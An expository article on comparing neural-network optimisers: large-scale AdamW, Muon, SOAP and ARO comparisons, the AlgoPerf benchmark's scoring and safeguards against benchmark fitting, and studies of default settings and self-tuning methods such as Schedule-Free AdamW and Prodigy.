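$$\Delta W \leftarrow 0.2\,\sqrt{mn}\,\frac{\Delta W}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert}.$$

The factor of 0.2 comes from the averaging in Adam's numerator. If the gradients were pure noise, their average with $\beta_1=0.9$ would typically be $\sqrt{(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)} \approx 0.23$ times the size of a single gradient.

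Under these rules, AdamW needed 1.3 to 1.35 times as much data as ARO, a new optimiser that rotates each gradient matrix before applying a simpler update. ARO's speed-up over Muon was 1.1 to 1.15 times. Neither advantage shrank as the models grew to 8 billion active weights.

The protocol should be fair to AdamW on learning rate, because the researchers tuned the rate directly only for AdamW. A separate search for ARO could only have improved its results. The comparison between ARO and Muon is less secure, since both inherited their rates, which may have suited one method better than the other. RMS matching makes steps equally long, which helps to isolate the effect of their direction, but the best length may differ between optimisers. Wen and colleagues suggest that matching step sizes works best at fairly low learning rates, while AdamW can do better at higher ones.

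### Muon and SOAP at very large scale

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, Muon and SOAP on much larger models at NVIDIA. The models ranged from a standard network with 8 billion weights to a mixture of experts with 72 billion, 8 billion of them active, and were trained on one to three trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP reached lower losses than AdamW.

These results use a modified version of SOAP. The standard code recalculates SOAP's coordinate system only every ten steps or so, which caused spikes in the loss with large batches. A model with 621 million weights recovered, but one with 8 billion diverged, so tests on small models alone would not have shown how serious the problem was. Recalculating the coordinates at every step, with the newest gradient included, solved it.

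Khona and colleagues used RMS matching to transfer learning rates between optimisers, gave every method a weight decay of 0.1, and did not tune $\epsilon$ systematically. This saves much compute, but experiments on smaller models show that sharing a weight decay can affect the comparison. When Wen and colleagues used AdamW to train a model with 1.2 billion weights on the Chinchilla amount of data, a decay of 0.1 gave a loss 0.011 higher than a decay of 0.2. Using 0.1 for AdamW would have raised Muon's apparent lead from 0.019 to 0.030. The best decay may be different for a 72-billion-weight model, so AdamW was not necessarily at a disadvantage in Khona and colleagues' experiments.

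Their 72-billion-weight comparison also changed more than the optimiser. Muon used twice AdamW's batch size and increased it gradually at the start of training, while AdamW's batch size was constant. Muon scored higher than AdamW on coding tasks (63.5% against 59.0%) but lower on mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%). In one comparison with equal batch sizes, on the model with 30 billion weights, Muon was about level with AdamW on coding and 2.9 points ahead on mathematics.

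These results seem to conflict with the finding that Muon's advantage almost disappears at 1.2 billion weights. Batch size may explain much of the difference. Wen and colleagues trained AdamW with the batch size that suited it, about a million tokens on their largest model. Raising it to about four million, with the other settings unchanged, increased AdamW's loss by 0.08. Gong and colleagues used batches of one to 14 million tokens, and Khona and colleagues used at least 25 million in their main comparisons. They report that Muon and SOAP still trained well at up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse.

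An advantage that appears only at large batch sizes is still useful, because a laboratory with thousands of processors has good reason to use them. But LAMB's designers had also reported that Adam failed at large batch sizes, and Adam caught up after retuning. Khona and colleagues scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so it doubled when the batch grew fourfold. Retuning AdamW's learning rate, weight decay and betas at each batch size would show how much of its decline comes from the update rule.

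## A benchmark in which each entry brings its own search space

People who introduce an optimiser usually also tune the baseline it has to beat. Dahl and colleagues designed the AlgoPerf benchmark to separate these two jobs. In this competition, each team submits a method with instructions for tuning it, so every entry competes against baselines tuned by people who wanted them to win.

MLCommons runs AlgoPerf under two sets of rules. External tuning allows several trials on each workload and scores the best one, while self-tuning counts all time spent on adaptation as training time.

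### From entry to score

An external-tuning entry consists of code and a search space, which must be the same for every workload. Teams can submit a fixed list of settings instead of a search space. The code sets up the optimiser, updates the weights, selects the training examples for each step, and gives a batch size for each workload. The benchmark supplies everything else, including the networks, the data loading and the timing code.

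The first competition, which Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues describe in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), had eight workloads. MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* results page gives these targets and time limits, for a machine with eight V100 graphics processors:

| Workload | Target on validation data | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ad-click prediction | Loss of 0.1237 | 2.1 hours |
| MRI reconstruction | Similarity of 0.7237 | 2.5 hours |
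| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Error of 22.6% | 17.5 hours |
| Vision Transformer on ImageNet | Error of 22.7% | 21.5 hours |
| Conformer speech recogniser | Word error rate of 8.6% | 17.0 hours |
| DeepSpeech speech recogniser | Word error rate of 12.0% | 15.4 hours |
| Molecular property prediction | Mean average precision of 0.281 | 5.1 hours |
| Translation | BLEU score of 30.8 | 13.4 hours |

Dahl and colleagues set the original targets by running 200 trials each of AdamW, NAdamW, Nesterov momentum and heavy-ball momentum on every workload. They then retrained with the best setting on 20 seeds and used the median result as the target. These runs had only three quarters of the time limit for entries, so a good entry has some time to spare. The organisers eased four of the targets slightly before the competition.

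Scoring an entry on one workload takes four steps:

1. Quasirandom search draws five settings from the entry's search space. If the team submitted a list of five settings, the organisers use those.
2. Each setting trains the network until it reaches the validation target or runs out of time.
3. The time of the fastest trial becomes the result of this tuning study. The other four trials do not add to it, because the rules imitate a user with five machines working in parallel.
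4. The organisers repeat the study with new random seeds until they have five results, and the entry's time is the median.

Suppose the fastest trials in four studies take 9, 10, 10 and 14 hours, and no trial in the fifth study reaches the target. The median is 10 hours. The mean would be infinite because of the one failed study, and taking the best study would reward luck. Dahl and colleagues compare the five studies to five practitioners who use the same search space independently, so the median estimates what a typical user can expect.

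An entry therefore needs to succeed in at least three of the five studies. On ResNet-50, three methods, including the eventual winner, reached the target in only one or two studies, so they got no credit for that workload.

The 2023 design allowed 20 trials per study. The organisers cut this to five before the entry deadline, mainly to save compute but also to make it harder to fit an entry to the benchmark. With only five settings, an entry can no longer include a separate best setting for each of the eight workloads.

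The original rules also set a target on test data. The trial that reached the validation target first would have won the study, but its score would have been its time to the test target. The organisers dropped the test targets because choosing hyperparameters for unseen test data complicated the evaluation. The benchmark now uses the same validation data to choose the winning trial and to score it, so the score is less informative about error on new examples.

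### Turning times into a score

The time to target, $t_{s,w}$, is the time entry $s$ needs to reach the target on workload $w$. It is infinite if the entry misses the target. Dividing by the fastest entry's time on the same workload gives a ratio:

$$r_{s,w}=\frac{t_{s,w}}{\min_{s'} t_{s',w}} .$$

The fastest entry has a ratio of 1, and an entry that takes twice as long has a ratio of 2. A performance profile, $\rho_s(\tau)$, is the fraction of workloads on which entry $s$ has a ratio of at most $\tau$. The benchmark score is the average height of the profile between 1 and 4:

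$$B_s=\frac{1}{3}\int_1^4 \rho_s(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

This is easier to calculate than it looks. A workload with ratio $r$ earns $(4-r)/3$ points if $r$ is below 4 and nothing otherwise, and the score is the average over workloads. Here are two invented entries on three workloads:

| Workload | Time for A | Time for B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 15 hours | 1 | 0.83 |
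| 2 | 20 hours | 10 hours | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 hours | Missed | 1 | 0 |

A's profile starts at 2/3, because A is the fastest on two workloads, and rises to 1 at $\tau=2$. B's profile starts at 1/3, rises to 2/3 at $\tau=1.5$ and stays there. The scores are 0.89 for A and 0.61 for B.

Suppose an entry C joins that fails on the first two workloads but finishes the third in one hour. A takes six times as long as C on the third, so it loses its point there and its score falls to 0.56. B is now ahead of A, although neither has changed. Dahl and colleagues accept this effect, arguing that if a specialised method is four times faster on some problem, people with that problem will probably use it.

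### Safeguards against fitting the benchmark

Teams know the eight workloads in advance. Before submitting, they can tune on them with any hardware and any amount of compute to find a search space, a list of settings or a single default. They can also submit an update rule that was itself learned from examples, provided that they disclose the tasks it was trained on. The designers allow this because the result has to work on every workload, so it may also work on new ones.

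Teams may not store information specific to a workload, such as its best hyperparameters or pre-trained weights. Their code also may not recognise a workload, for example by checking the shapes of the network's weight matrices, and then look up suitable settings. The code can still respond to general features, for example by applying one update rule to convolutional layers and another to the rest. A jury decides whether doubtful entries break the spirit of the rules.

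A list of settings could still contain a stored answer for each workload, since the search tries them all and keeps the best. The benchmark therefore also tests entries on altered workloads. Dahl and colleagues published three variants of each workload, with changes such as a different activation function (the nonlinear function between layers) or different initial weights. After all teams have submitted their code, the organisers choose at random which variants to use. An entry that misses the target on a variant, or takes more than four times as long as the fastest entry to reach it, gets no credit for the original workload.

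Dahl and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to make good variants, which had to shift the best hyperparameters without ruining the network. NAdamW's best settings often stayed the same even when the change made training harder. The competition used six variants, and the NAdamW baseline reached all six targets within the time limits, so the variants were a fairly mild test for a method like this baseline.

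### Twelve baselines from four update rules

Before the competition, Dahl and colleagues tested how much the search space alone affects the score. They paired each of four update rules with three search spaces and allowed 20 trials per study. They tuned $\beta_1$ (or the momentum coefficient) along with the other hyperparameters in the first space, and fixed it at 0.9 in the second. The third was a list of 20 settings that had done well on individual workloads in the earlier 200-trial searches.

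| Update rule | $\beta_1$ or momentum tuned | Fixed at 0.9 | List of 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.850 | 0.600 | 0.836 |
| AdamW | 0.600 | 0.597 | 0.725 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0 | 0 | 0.233 |
| Heavy-ball momentum | 0 | 0 | 0.231 |

NAdamW performs much better than AdamW when $\beta_1$ is tuned for both, and about the same when $\beta_1$ is fixed for both. AdamW with a list performs better than NAdamW with $\beta_1$ fixed. Someone could make either rule look better by choosing a particular pair of reasonable search spaces.

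The momentum methods' scores of zero are also a result of the search spaces. With 200 trials per workload, the two methods had set three of the eight targets. But their best settings differed so much between workloads that a single set of ranges had to be very wide, and 20 trials rarely landed near a good setting for any one workload. The lists avoided this problem, but they contained settings already known to work on these eight workloads, an advantage they would lose on a new one. The baseline scores were also calculated without the rule about variants, which might have exposed this advantage.

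### The first competition

The competition attracted 18 entries from ten teams across both sets of rules. In external tuning, five entries beat the baseline, which was NAdamW with a cosine schedule. These were the top eight:

| Entry | Score | Average time saved against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | 0.7784 | 27.87% |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.7077 | 26.60% |
| Generalized Adam | 0.6383 | 10.89% |
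| Cyclic LR | 0.6301 | 10.67% |
| NadamP | 0.5909 | 3.37% |
| NAdamW baseline | 0.5707 | 0% |
| Amos | 0.4918 | 1.46% |
| CASPR Adaptive | 0.4722 | 24.33% |

Distributed Shampoo, from a team at Meta, is a version of Shampoo for training on several processors, and its team submitted a list of five settings. Schedule-Free AdamW replaces the learning-rate schedule with a running average of the weights. The next table gives the share of the time limit that each method needed:

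| Workload | Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-click prediction | 65% | 67% | 94% |
| MRI reconstruction | 15% | 13% | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Vision Transformer | 43% | 57% | 91% |
| Conformer | 78% | 92% | 90% |
| DeepSpeech | 62% | 78% | 65% |
| Molecular properties | 18% | 29% | 42% |
| Translation | 80% | 33% | 86% |

Shampoo was the fastest entry on only two workloads, ad clicks and the Vision Transformer, but it won by doing fairly well almost everywhere. Only Generalized Adam, whose search space covers AdamW, NAdamW and SGD, reliably reached the ResNet-50 target, with 3% of its time left.

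Shampoo's margin was 27.87%, which Kasimbeg and colleagues round to 28% in the text of the paper and 30% in their conference slides. The figure comes from dividing Shampoo's time by the baseline's on each workload and taking the geometric mean of the eight ratios. By this measure, Shampoo took about 72% of the baseline's time, so it was about 1.39 times as fast. An entry that missed a target counts as having reached it at the time limit, which makes ResNet-50 a tie. On the other seven workloads, Shampoo took about 31% less time on average.

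Part of Shampoo's margin comes from the choice of baseline. Cyclic LR also uses NAdamW, but its learning rate rises and falls several times during training, and it was 10.67% faster than the baseline. Shampoo took about 19% less time than Cyclic LR. That is still a considerable improvement, and it is better evidence for Shampoo than most published speed-ups, because a rival team had tried to tune NAdamW as well as possible.

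The workloads may also have favoured Shampoo. In 2023, three of them (ad clicks, MRI and molecular properties) spent most of their time preparing data while the graphics processors sat idle. An optimiser that does more computation per step can use this idle time, adding little to the training time. Shampoo saved about 42% on those three workloads, compared with about 22% on the four others that both methods completed. The designers had planned to speed up the data preparation, so the effect may have been smaller by the time of the competition.

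### How secure the ranking is

Kasimbeg and colleagues describe the top entries as surprisingly robust to changes in the workloads. Shampoo reached the target on all six variants, including the ResNet-50 variant, though it had missed the target on the original ResNet-50 workload. But the variant rule affected the ranking mostly through the speed of one other entry.

On the molecular property prediction workload, CASPR Adaptive, a method related to Shampoo, needed only 12% of the time limit to reach the target on both the original workload and its variant. Schedule-Free AdamW also reached both targets, but it needed 61% of the limit on the variant, more than four times as long as CASPR Adaptive, and so lost all credit for the workload. Four other methods, including the baseline, lost credit for the same reason. Across the external-tuning competition, the variant rule cancelled seven results,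 six for being too slow compared with CASPR Adaptive and one for failing to train the variant.

This is the same effect as in the invented example, and it was large enough to decide first place. The published times imply that without CASPR Adaptive, Schedule-Free AdamW would have scored about 0.81 and Shampoo about 0.80. In the paper's own results, Shampoo leads only narrowly without any variant rules, 0.7784 to 0.7740, and loses 0.77 to 0.81 without the molecular workload. It stays first if any other single workload is left out.

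The competition is therefore good evidence that Shampoo and Schedule-Free AdamW both train faster than the NAdamW baseline under these conditions, but not that Shampoo is the better of the two, since their average times differ by only about 2%.

### The number of trials

The budgets of 20 and five trials are both arbitrary. Dahl and colleagues chose 20 because more would have required too much compute, and because they wanted external tuning to be clearly different from self-tuning, which has only one trial. The competition's five trials bring external tuning closer to self-tuning than Dahl and colleagues intended.

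The number of trials allowed could affect which method wins. Kasimbeg and colleagues (2026) took 100 settings for each of four methods and estimated the best score a search of a given size would find. With up to five trials, a version of DiLoCo, which combines inner AdamW steps with an outer loop of Nesterov momentum, did best on average because almost none of its settings failed. NAdamW and Muon overtook it with larger budgets.

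The designers answer that a method's inventors should publish tuning instructions for several budgets. That would help users, but the competition does not reward it, since a team needs a search space for only one budget. Scoring each entry at two or three budgets would be a better test. It need not take many more runs, because the organisers could estimate scores at the smaller budgets from the runs at the largest, as in a tuning curve.

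### Rewarding good search spaces

AlgoPerf also rewards skill at writing search spaces. A team with a better update rule can lose to one that had more compute for finding its five hyperparameter settings. The designers intended this, pointing out that users need search spaces but research papers give very little guidance on constructing them. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, Kasimbeg and colleagues add that experiments can measure only specific implementations, not the abstract ideas behind them.

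This answer is useful to someone choosing a method, who can copy the winning search space along with the code, but less useful to someone who wants to know why Shampoo won. MLCommons has published all the entries and their training logs, so other researchers could rerun Shampoo's update rule with a different search space or give Schedule-Free AdamW more trials.

Some of the benchmark's designers worked on entries themselves and knew the workloads well, which gave them an advantage that the rules do not remove. For this reason, MLCommons barred certain entries from the prize money, including those from organisations affiliated with the working group's chairs, but it still ranked them.

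### Cost and scale

Under the 2023 rules, fully tuning and scoring one external-tuning entry would have taken up to 23,200 hours on the official machine, or more than two and a half years. Fewer trials, shorter time limits and runs that stopped early reduced this to an average of 3,469 hours in the competition, still almost five months of machine time, which few university groups could afford.

Dahl and colleagues reply that laboratories training large language models routinely spend far more on experiments. They planned to find sponsors for teams with less money, and to screen entries first on three workloads that needed less compute, but the organisers had enough compute to score every entry in full. This was fortunate, because the three-workload ranking would have put Schedule-Free AdamW first and changed the rank of several others.

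After the competition, the organisers recommended dropping the variants, shortening the time limits and running three studies instead of five. The reduction in studies alone would save 40% of the compute. They thought the variants probably did not justify the resources they used, and that one or two additional workloads would serve a similar purpose. Dropping the variants would also have removed most of CASPR Adaptive's effect on the ranking.

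Dahl and colleagues acknowledge that the workloads are small by current standards and that the first competition had no language model. They expect the results to be relevant at a range of scales but agree that only direct measurement could confirm this. The 2026 version adds a language model and runs on four A100 processors, but the basic time limit for that workload is only about nine hours.

Using one machine also restricts the batch size, since most teams choose a batch that nearly fills the memory. AlgoPerf therefore cannot test the claim from the previous section that Muon and SOAP gain most from batches of many millions of tokens. Teams also learn from the target and time limit what error is achievable and roughly how long to train, which someone with a new task would not know. A team can plan its learning-rate schedule around the time limit, while a user training a new network would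 first have to guess how long the run should be.

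## Default settings and self-tuning methods

Many people run an optimiser once, with the default settings supplied by its designers or the software. Comparing optimisers this way is a tuning protocol with a budget of one trial and a search space of one setting. Whoever chose that setting usually tried others first.

### The searches behind a default

Few publications record how default values were chosen. *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* describes standard default values as "of uncertain quality and provenance".

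Dahl and colleagues argue that the tuning hidden in a method's design is nearly impossible to measure, but harmless if the method also works on new workloads. Users then benefit from a search that somebody else ran. If the default works only on the tasks its designers tried, the published results overstate what a user's single run will achieve.

The tasks used to tune a default can matter more than the amount of tuning. In 2020, Metz and colleagues published lists of ready-made settings based on a large library of small training tasks. *Training neural networks faster* reports that these lists failed on every AlgoPerf workload tested. Its own five-setting lists for NAdamW, described earlier, came from a search on AlgoPerf workloads and reached the target on seven of the eight when each workload was left out in turn. The paper attributes the older lists' failure to tuning on tasks unlike those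 practitioners usually face.

### Rules for a single run

AlgoPerf's self-tuning rules test defaults directly, because each study is a single run with no tuning trials outside it. A team can use one setting for every workload or submit code that adjusts its own settings during the timed run. These adjustments must save more time than they use to improve the result.

The 2023 design gave self-tuning submissions three times the external-tuning time limit to make up for their lack of trials. In the first competition, the self-tuning winner never needed more than the external limit on any workload it completed. Kasimbeg and colleagues, who analysed that competition, therefore recommended a much shorter allowance, and the 2026 version allows 1.5 times the external limit.

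The most successful "self-tuning" entries use one fixed setting that their designers found beforehand, so the name is a little misleading. One entry in the first competition did search during the timed run, by trying three fixed NAdamW settings one after another. It scored 0.331, while the official baseline, which ran NAdamW with one setting, scored 0.819. On ad-click prediction, the sequential entry took 2.96 times the external limit to reach the target, and the baseline took 0.75 times. Under the rules, only searching done during the run counts towards an entry's time, so teams have good reason to do all their tuning in advance.

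### Schedule-Free AdamW

Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning category in both the first competition and the 2026 results. It keeps the learning rate constant after a warm-up and averages the weights instead of decaying the rate. The method tracks two versions of the weights, a fast-moving one, $z$, and its running average, $x$. It calculates gradients at a mixture of the two, $y$:

$$y_t = (1-\beta)\,z_t + \beta\,x_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\, G(y_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + c_t\,(z_{t+1} - x_t).$$

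Here $G$ is the direction AdamW would step in, and $c_t$ is about $1/(t+1)$, which makes $x$ the average of all the $z$ values so far. With the usual $\beta$ of 0.9, if a weight's latest $z$ value is 2 and its average $x$ is 1, the method calculates the gradient at 1.1. The finished network uses $x$. The user doesn't have to choose the length of the run in advance, but still has to set the learning rate, $\beta$, the weight decay and the warm-up.

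In the first competition, Schedule-Free AdamW scored 0.854 to the baseline's 0.819 and was the only entry to beat it. The table gives the share of the external time limit that each needed, along with the times of a separate Schedule-Free entry that had five settings to try under the external rules:

| Workload | Schedule-Free, one setting | NAdamW baseline, one setting | Schedule-Free, five settings |
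|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-click prediction | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| MRI reconstruction | 15% | 22% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Vision Transformer | 68% | 95% | 57% |
| Conformer | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| DeepSpeech | 88% | 65% | 78% |
| Molecular properties | 32% | 46% | 29% |
| Translation | 94% | 84% | 33% |

On average, Schedule-Free AdamW was about 8% faster than the baseline. It was roughly 30% faster on three workloads and slower on three others, so a different mix of workloads could have reversed the result. MLCommons paid no prize in this category, partly because its baselines were hard to beat and partly because of the affiliations mentioned earlier.

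Using five settings instead of one reduced Schedule-Free AdamW's training time modestly on most workloads and by almost two thirds on translation. The single-setting version would have scored 0.480 and come eighth under the external rules. It was still about 10% faster than the external baseline on the seven workloads that both completed, even though the baseline could use the best of five trials.

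A method's design can contain hidden tuning, as this one's did. Its designers had removed AdamW's ordinary momentum because it gave no benefit in early experiments, which used small models and processors that could handle only fairly small batches. In *ScheduleFree+*, Defazio (2026) tested the method on a language model with 120 million weights and found that its loss became much worse at a batch size of two million tokens, while AdamW's did not until four million. Restoring momentum with a coefficient of 0.75 let the method use batches as large as AdamW's. The original design had in effect fixed this coefficient at zero because the early experiments were run under conditions where it did not matter.

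Schedule-Free AdamW also needed an unusually small weight decay. In one of Defazio's experiments, a decay of 0.002 worked much better than 0.05. With the larger value, the gradients more than doubled in size during training, which made the effective learning rate rise when it should have stayed level. The smaller value let the weights grow, which happened to cancel this effect but led to unpredictable behaviour in larger models and longer runs. Defazio instead divides the step by the size of the gradient, which allows a normal weight decay.

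The revised method reached the same loss as a standard schedule in 31% less training time on runs of 1,000 tokens per weight. It had no advantage in final loss on runs of 20 to 100 tokens per weight. Defazio also led the original work, so these comparisons come from a designer of the method.

### Removing the learning rate

Other researchers have tried to remove the learning rate itself. Many of their methods start from a result about convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and so have no misleading local dips. If gradients are never larger than $G$, the best constant learning rate for a run of $K$ steps is

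$$\eta = \frac{D}{G\sqrt{K}},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. AdaGrad already adapts to $G$. DoG, D-Adaptation and Prodigy also estimate $D$ during training. DoG, for example, uses the greatest distance the weights have travelled from their starting point so far. Mechanic takes a different approach and wraps a learning-rate tuner around an existing optimiser such as Adam. MoMo builds on a formula called the Polyak step size, which divides the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss by the squared size of the gradient. This replaces the learning rate with a guess about the lowest possible loss, which MoMo sets to zero by default and can refine as it goes.

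Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, tested seven self-tuning methods on eight AlgoPerf workloads, using one setting per method. They began with the default values from papers and public code, without weight decay or an added schedule. Only one of the ten versions they tested this way reached the target on any workload, and it did so on just one.

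This was a harsh test, because the designers of several of these methods recommend adding a learning-rate schedule. The researchers then tried 200 combinations of warm-up, weight decay, betas and other regularisation settings on all the workloads, looking for one that did well everywhere. Of these methods, only Prodigy and Mechanic had any setting that reached more than two targets. The researchers searched at three planned run lengths for Prodigy, Mechanic, AdamW and NAdamW, using 4,800 training runs to choose each method's single setting. The AdamW and NAdamW searches used the same number of runs but also had to cover the learning rate.

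These are some of the best validation results for Prodigy before and after the search, with NAdamW's for comparison:

| Workload | Target | Prodigy, published defaults | Prodigy after the search | NAdamW after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, error | 22.6% | 31.7% | 22.3% | 22.6% |
| Vision Transformer, error | 22.7% | 25.1% | 20.8% | 21.4% |
| DeepSpeech, word error rate | 12.0% | 14.9% | 10.3% | 10.9% |
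| Translation, BLEU (higher is better) | 30.85 | 0.57 | 28.81 | 30.07 |

With its published defaults, Prodigy looks useless for translation and poor on the other workloads in the table. After the search, it beats NAdamW on three of these four workloads. Comparing the published Prodigy with the tuned NAdamW would therefore have measured mostly the difference in their defaults.

The final benchmark scores were close:

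| Method | Planned run length, as a share of the maximum | Score | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 33% | 0.498 | 4 |
| NAdamW | 66% | 0.480 | 5 |
| Prodigy | 66% | 0.477 | 5 |
| Mechanic | 33% | 0.469 | 4 |

The ranking of these four methods means little, because the scores depend heavily on which setting the search happened to pick. For each method and run length, the researchers retrained the three most promising settings with five seeds. AdamW's three settings at the 33% length scored 0.498, 0.248 and 0.125, and one of NAdamW's at the 66% length scored zero. The study does support the more modest conclusion that dropping the learning rate from the search made it no easier to find a setting that works everywhere. All four methods still needed a planned run length, and Prodigy's score fell from 0.477 to 0.245 when that length was halved.

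Kasimbeg and colleagues also added Schedule-Free AdamW's times from the first competition to their comparison. Schedule-Free AdamW scored 0.860 and reached seven targets. The researchers suggest that removing the schedule may matter as much as removing the learning rate. But the competition's NAdamW baseline, which has an ordinary schedule, also reached seven targets with one setting, while the best NAdamW setting in their own search reached five. Although the competition used different hardware and a slightly easier target for ad clicks, much of Schedule-Free AdamW's lead in this comparison probably comes from a better search for its single setting.

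### The 2026 results

In autumn 2026, Kasimbeg and colleagues published self-tuning results for 13 entries on nine workloads, including the new language model. The entries used two software frameworks, PyTorch and JAX, and several methods appeared in both:

| Entry | Framework | Score | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 | PyTorch | 0.568 | 6 |
| AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW | PyTorch | 0.519 | 6 |
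| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 1 | PyTorch | 0.467 | 5 |
| NAdamW, first competition's baseline | JAX | 0.451 | 5 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 | JAX | 0.441 | 5 |
| Muon | PyTorch | 0.423 | 4 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 1 | JAX | 0.411 | 5 |
| NAdamW, newer entry | JAX | 0.384 | 4 |
| Cautious NAdamW | JAX | 0.314 | 4 |
| Muon | JAX | 0.285 | 3 |
| Lion | PyTorch | 0.278 | 4 |
| AdEMAMix | PyTorch | 0.246 | 3 |
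| DiLoCo | JAX | 0.130 | 2 |

The PyTorch and JAX implementations of Schedule-Free AdamW version 2 share their main hyperparameters, but their scores differ by 0.127, more than the gap between first and fourth place. The PyTorch implementation reached both speech-recognition targets and missed the Vision Transformer and language-model targets, while the JAX implementation did the opposite. A training step is much faster in PyTorch on DeepSpeech and faster in JAX on the Vision Transformer. The choice of software can therefore matter as much as the choice among the leading methods.

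Version 2 also corrected a mistake unrelated to the idea of averaging. Some networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers and stores their typical size. Version 1 measured these sizes at the mixed weights $y$, but the finished network uses the average $x$, so version 2 measures them at $x$. This made training stable on ResNet-50, but version 2 still missed the target there, as did every other entry.

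The time allowance also affected the winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, which reached the two speech-recognition targets only after the external limit had passed. The published times imply that it would have scored about 0.35 under that limit and come third, behind the NAdamW baseline (0.45) and Muon (0.42), which reached all their targets within it. Teams knew the longer limit in advance and might have chosen other settings for a shorter one. Still, the order depended on an allowance of 1.5 times the external limit, which is as arbitrary as the original allowance of three times.

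Dahl and colleagues consider hidden tuning harmless if a method works on new problems, and the new language-model workload tests whether the older entries do. The first competition had no language model, so nobody could have tuned those entries for one. The old NAdamW baseline reached the target in 43% of the time allowed. Version 1 of Schedule-Free AdamW took 27% in JAX, tying the fastest time, but missed the target in PyTorch. The JAX and PyTorch implementations used different batch sizes on this workload, which may explain the difference. These defaults did reasonably well, though one workload is not much evidence.

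### Two entries for Muon

The two Muon entries differed in framework, code efficiency and hyperparameters. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed these one at a time to find out why the PyTorch entry did so much better. Moving the JAX entry's settings to PyTorch raised the score by 0.012. Dividing Muon's matrix calculations among the processors, instead of having each processor repeat all of them, added 0.017. Better hyperparameters then added 0.109.

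| Muon in PyTorch | Each processor repeats the work | Processors share the work |
|---|---|---|
| JAX entry's settings | 0.297 | 0.314 |
| PyTorch entry's settings | 0.383 | 0.423 |

Faster code adds 0.040 with the better settings, more than twice what it adds with the worse ones, probably because saving time helps most when a run is already on course to reach the target. The hyperparameters matter more than the code in both columns. Neither entry had any outside trials under the rules, so the whole difference due to settings comes from work done before submission.

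Muon's rank also depends on how strictly the benchmark scores near misses. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier, the PyTorch entry rose from sixth place to first.

### Retention

A benchmark can also measure how much a method loses when it has to use one setting everywhere. Kasimbeg and colleagues call the share that it keeps its retention. They trained all nine workloads with 100 settings each of NAdamW, DiLoCo, Muon and AdEMAMix. If $T_w$ is the time limit on workload $w$ and $t_w(c)$ is the time that setting $c$ needs to reach the target, the speed score is

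$$S_w(c) = \frac{T_w}{t_w(c)} .$$

A run that reaches the target in half the time limit scores 2. For runs that miss the target, the researchers extend the validation curve to estimate when they would have reached it, and give a score of zero if that would take more than twice the limit. Retention is the average score of the best single setting, divided by the average score with the best setting for each workload:

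$$R = \frac{\max_c \frac19\sum_w S_w(c)}{\frac19\sum_w \max_c S_w(c)} .$$

Suppose two settings are tested on two workloads. The first setting scores 1.0 on one workload and 0.6 on the other, and the second setting has these scores reversed. Either setting averages 0.8, while tuning each workload separately averages 1.0, so retention is 80%. Retention is similar to $\Phi(H)$, but it uses average speed instead of the worst error.

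The last column of the results gives the share of the 100 settings whose average score was 0.2 or less:

| Method | Best single setting | Separate settings | Retention | Failed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% | 70% |
| DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% | 1% |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% | 71% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% | 85% |

A method can do better untuned without being the better optimiser, as these figures show. NAdamW beats Muon slightly when both use one setting everywhere. When both have separate settings, Muon has the highest score of the four and beats NAdamW by about 30%. Someone who can do only one run on an unfamiliar task has reason to prefer NAdamW, but a team that can tune for its own workload should try Muon.

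High retention doesn't show that a method is good, because a method that was equally slow with every setting would have a retention of 100%. DiLoCo retains more of its performance than Muon, but Muon is faster in both columns.

The 1% failure rate explains why DiLoCo does best with up to five trials. But the DiLoCo entry came last of 13 on the leaderboard, which gives no credit for a missed target. The speed score used for the first result gives partial credit for a run that would have reached the target later. DiLoCo therefore rarely fails badly in this search space, but is often too slow to reach the target in time.

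### How the search space affects retention

Retention depends on which settings are in the pool. In the two-workload example, adding a specialised setting that scores 1.5 on one workload and 0 on the other lowers retention from 80% to 64%. Adding a compromise setting that scores 0.9 on both instead raises it from 80% to 90%. A pool with only one setting always has a retention of 100%, so a narrow search space tends to raise retention.

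The four search spaces differed greatly in width. DiLoCo's inner optimiser is AdamW, so its learning rate is roughly comparable with NAdamW's. DiLoCo's learning rate ranged from 0.0003 to 0.001, a factor of about three, and NAdamW's from 0.00001 to 0.005, a factor of 500. DiLoCo's weight decay range was also narrower, at 0.1 to 0.4 compared with 0.01 to 0.5. Only about 7% of NAdamW's trials would fall inside both of DiLoCo's ranges. Somebody had evidently found a good region for DiLoCo before the 100 trials began.

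The other two search spaces were even wider. About a third of AdEMAMix's trials used a learning rate above NAdamW's maximum. Muon's learning rate for weight matrices was the product of two hyperparameters and could vary by a factor of a billion. High failure rates are unsurprising in spaces this wide, and they are weak evidence of how Muon or AdEMAMix would behave in ranges chosen as carefully as DiLoCo's.

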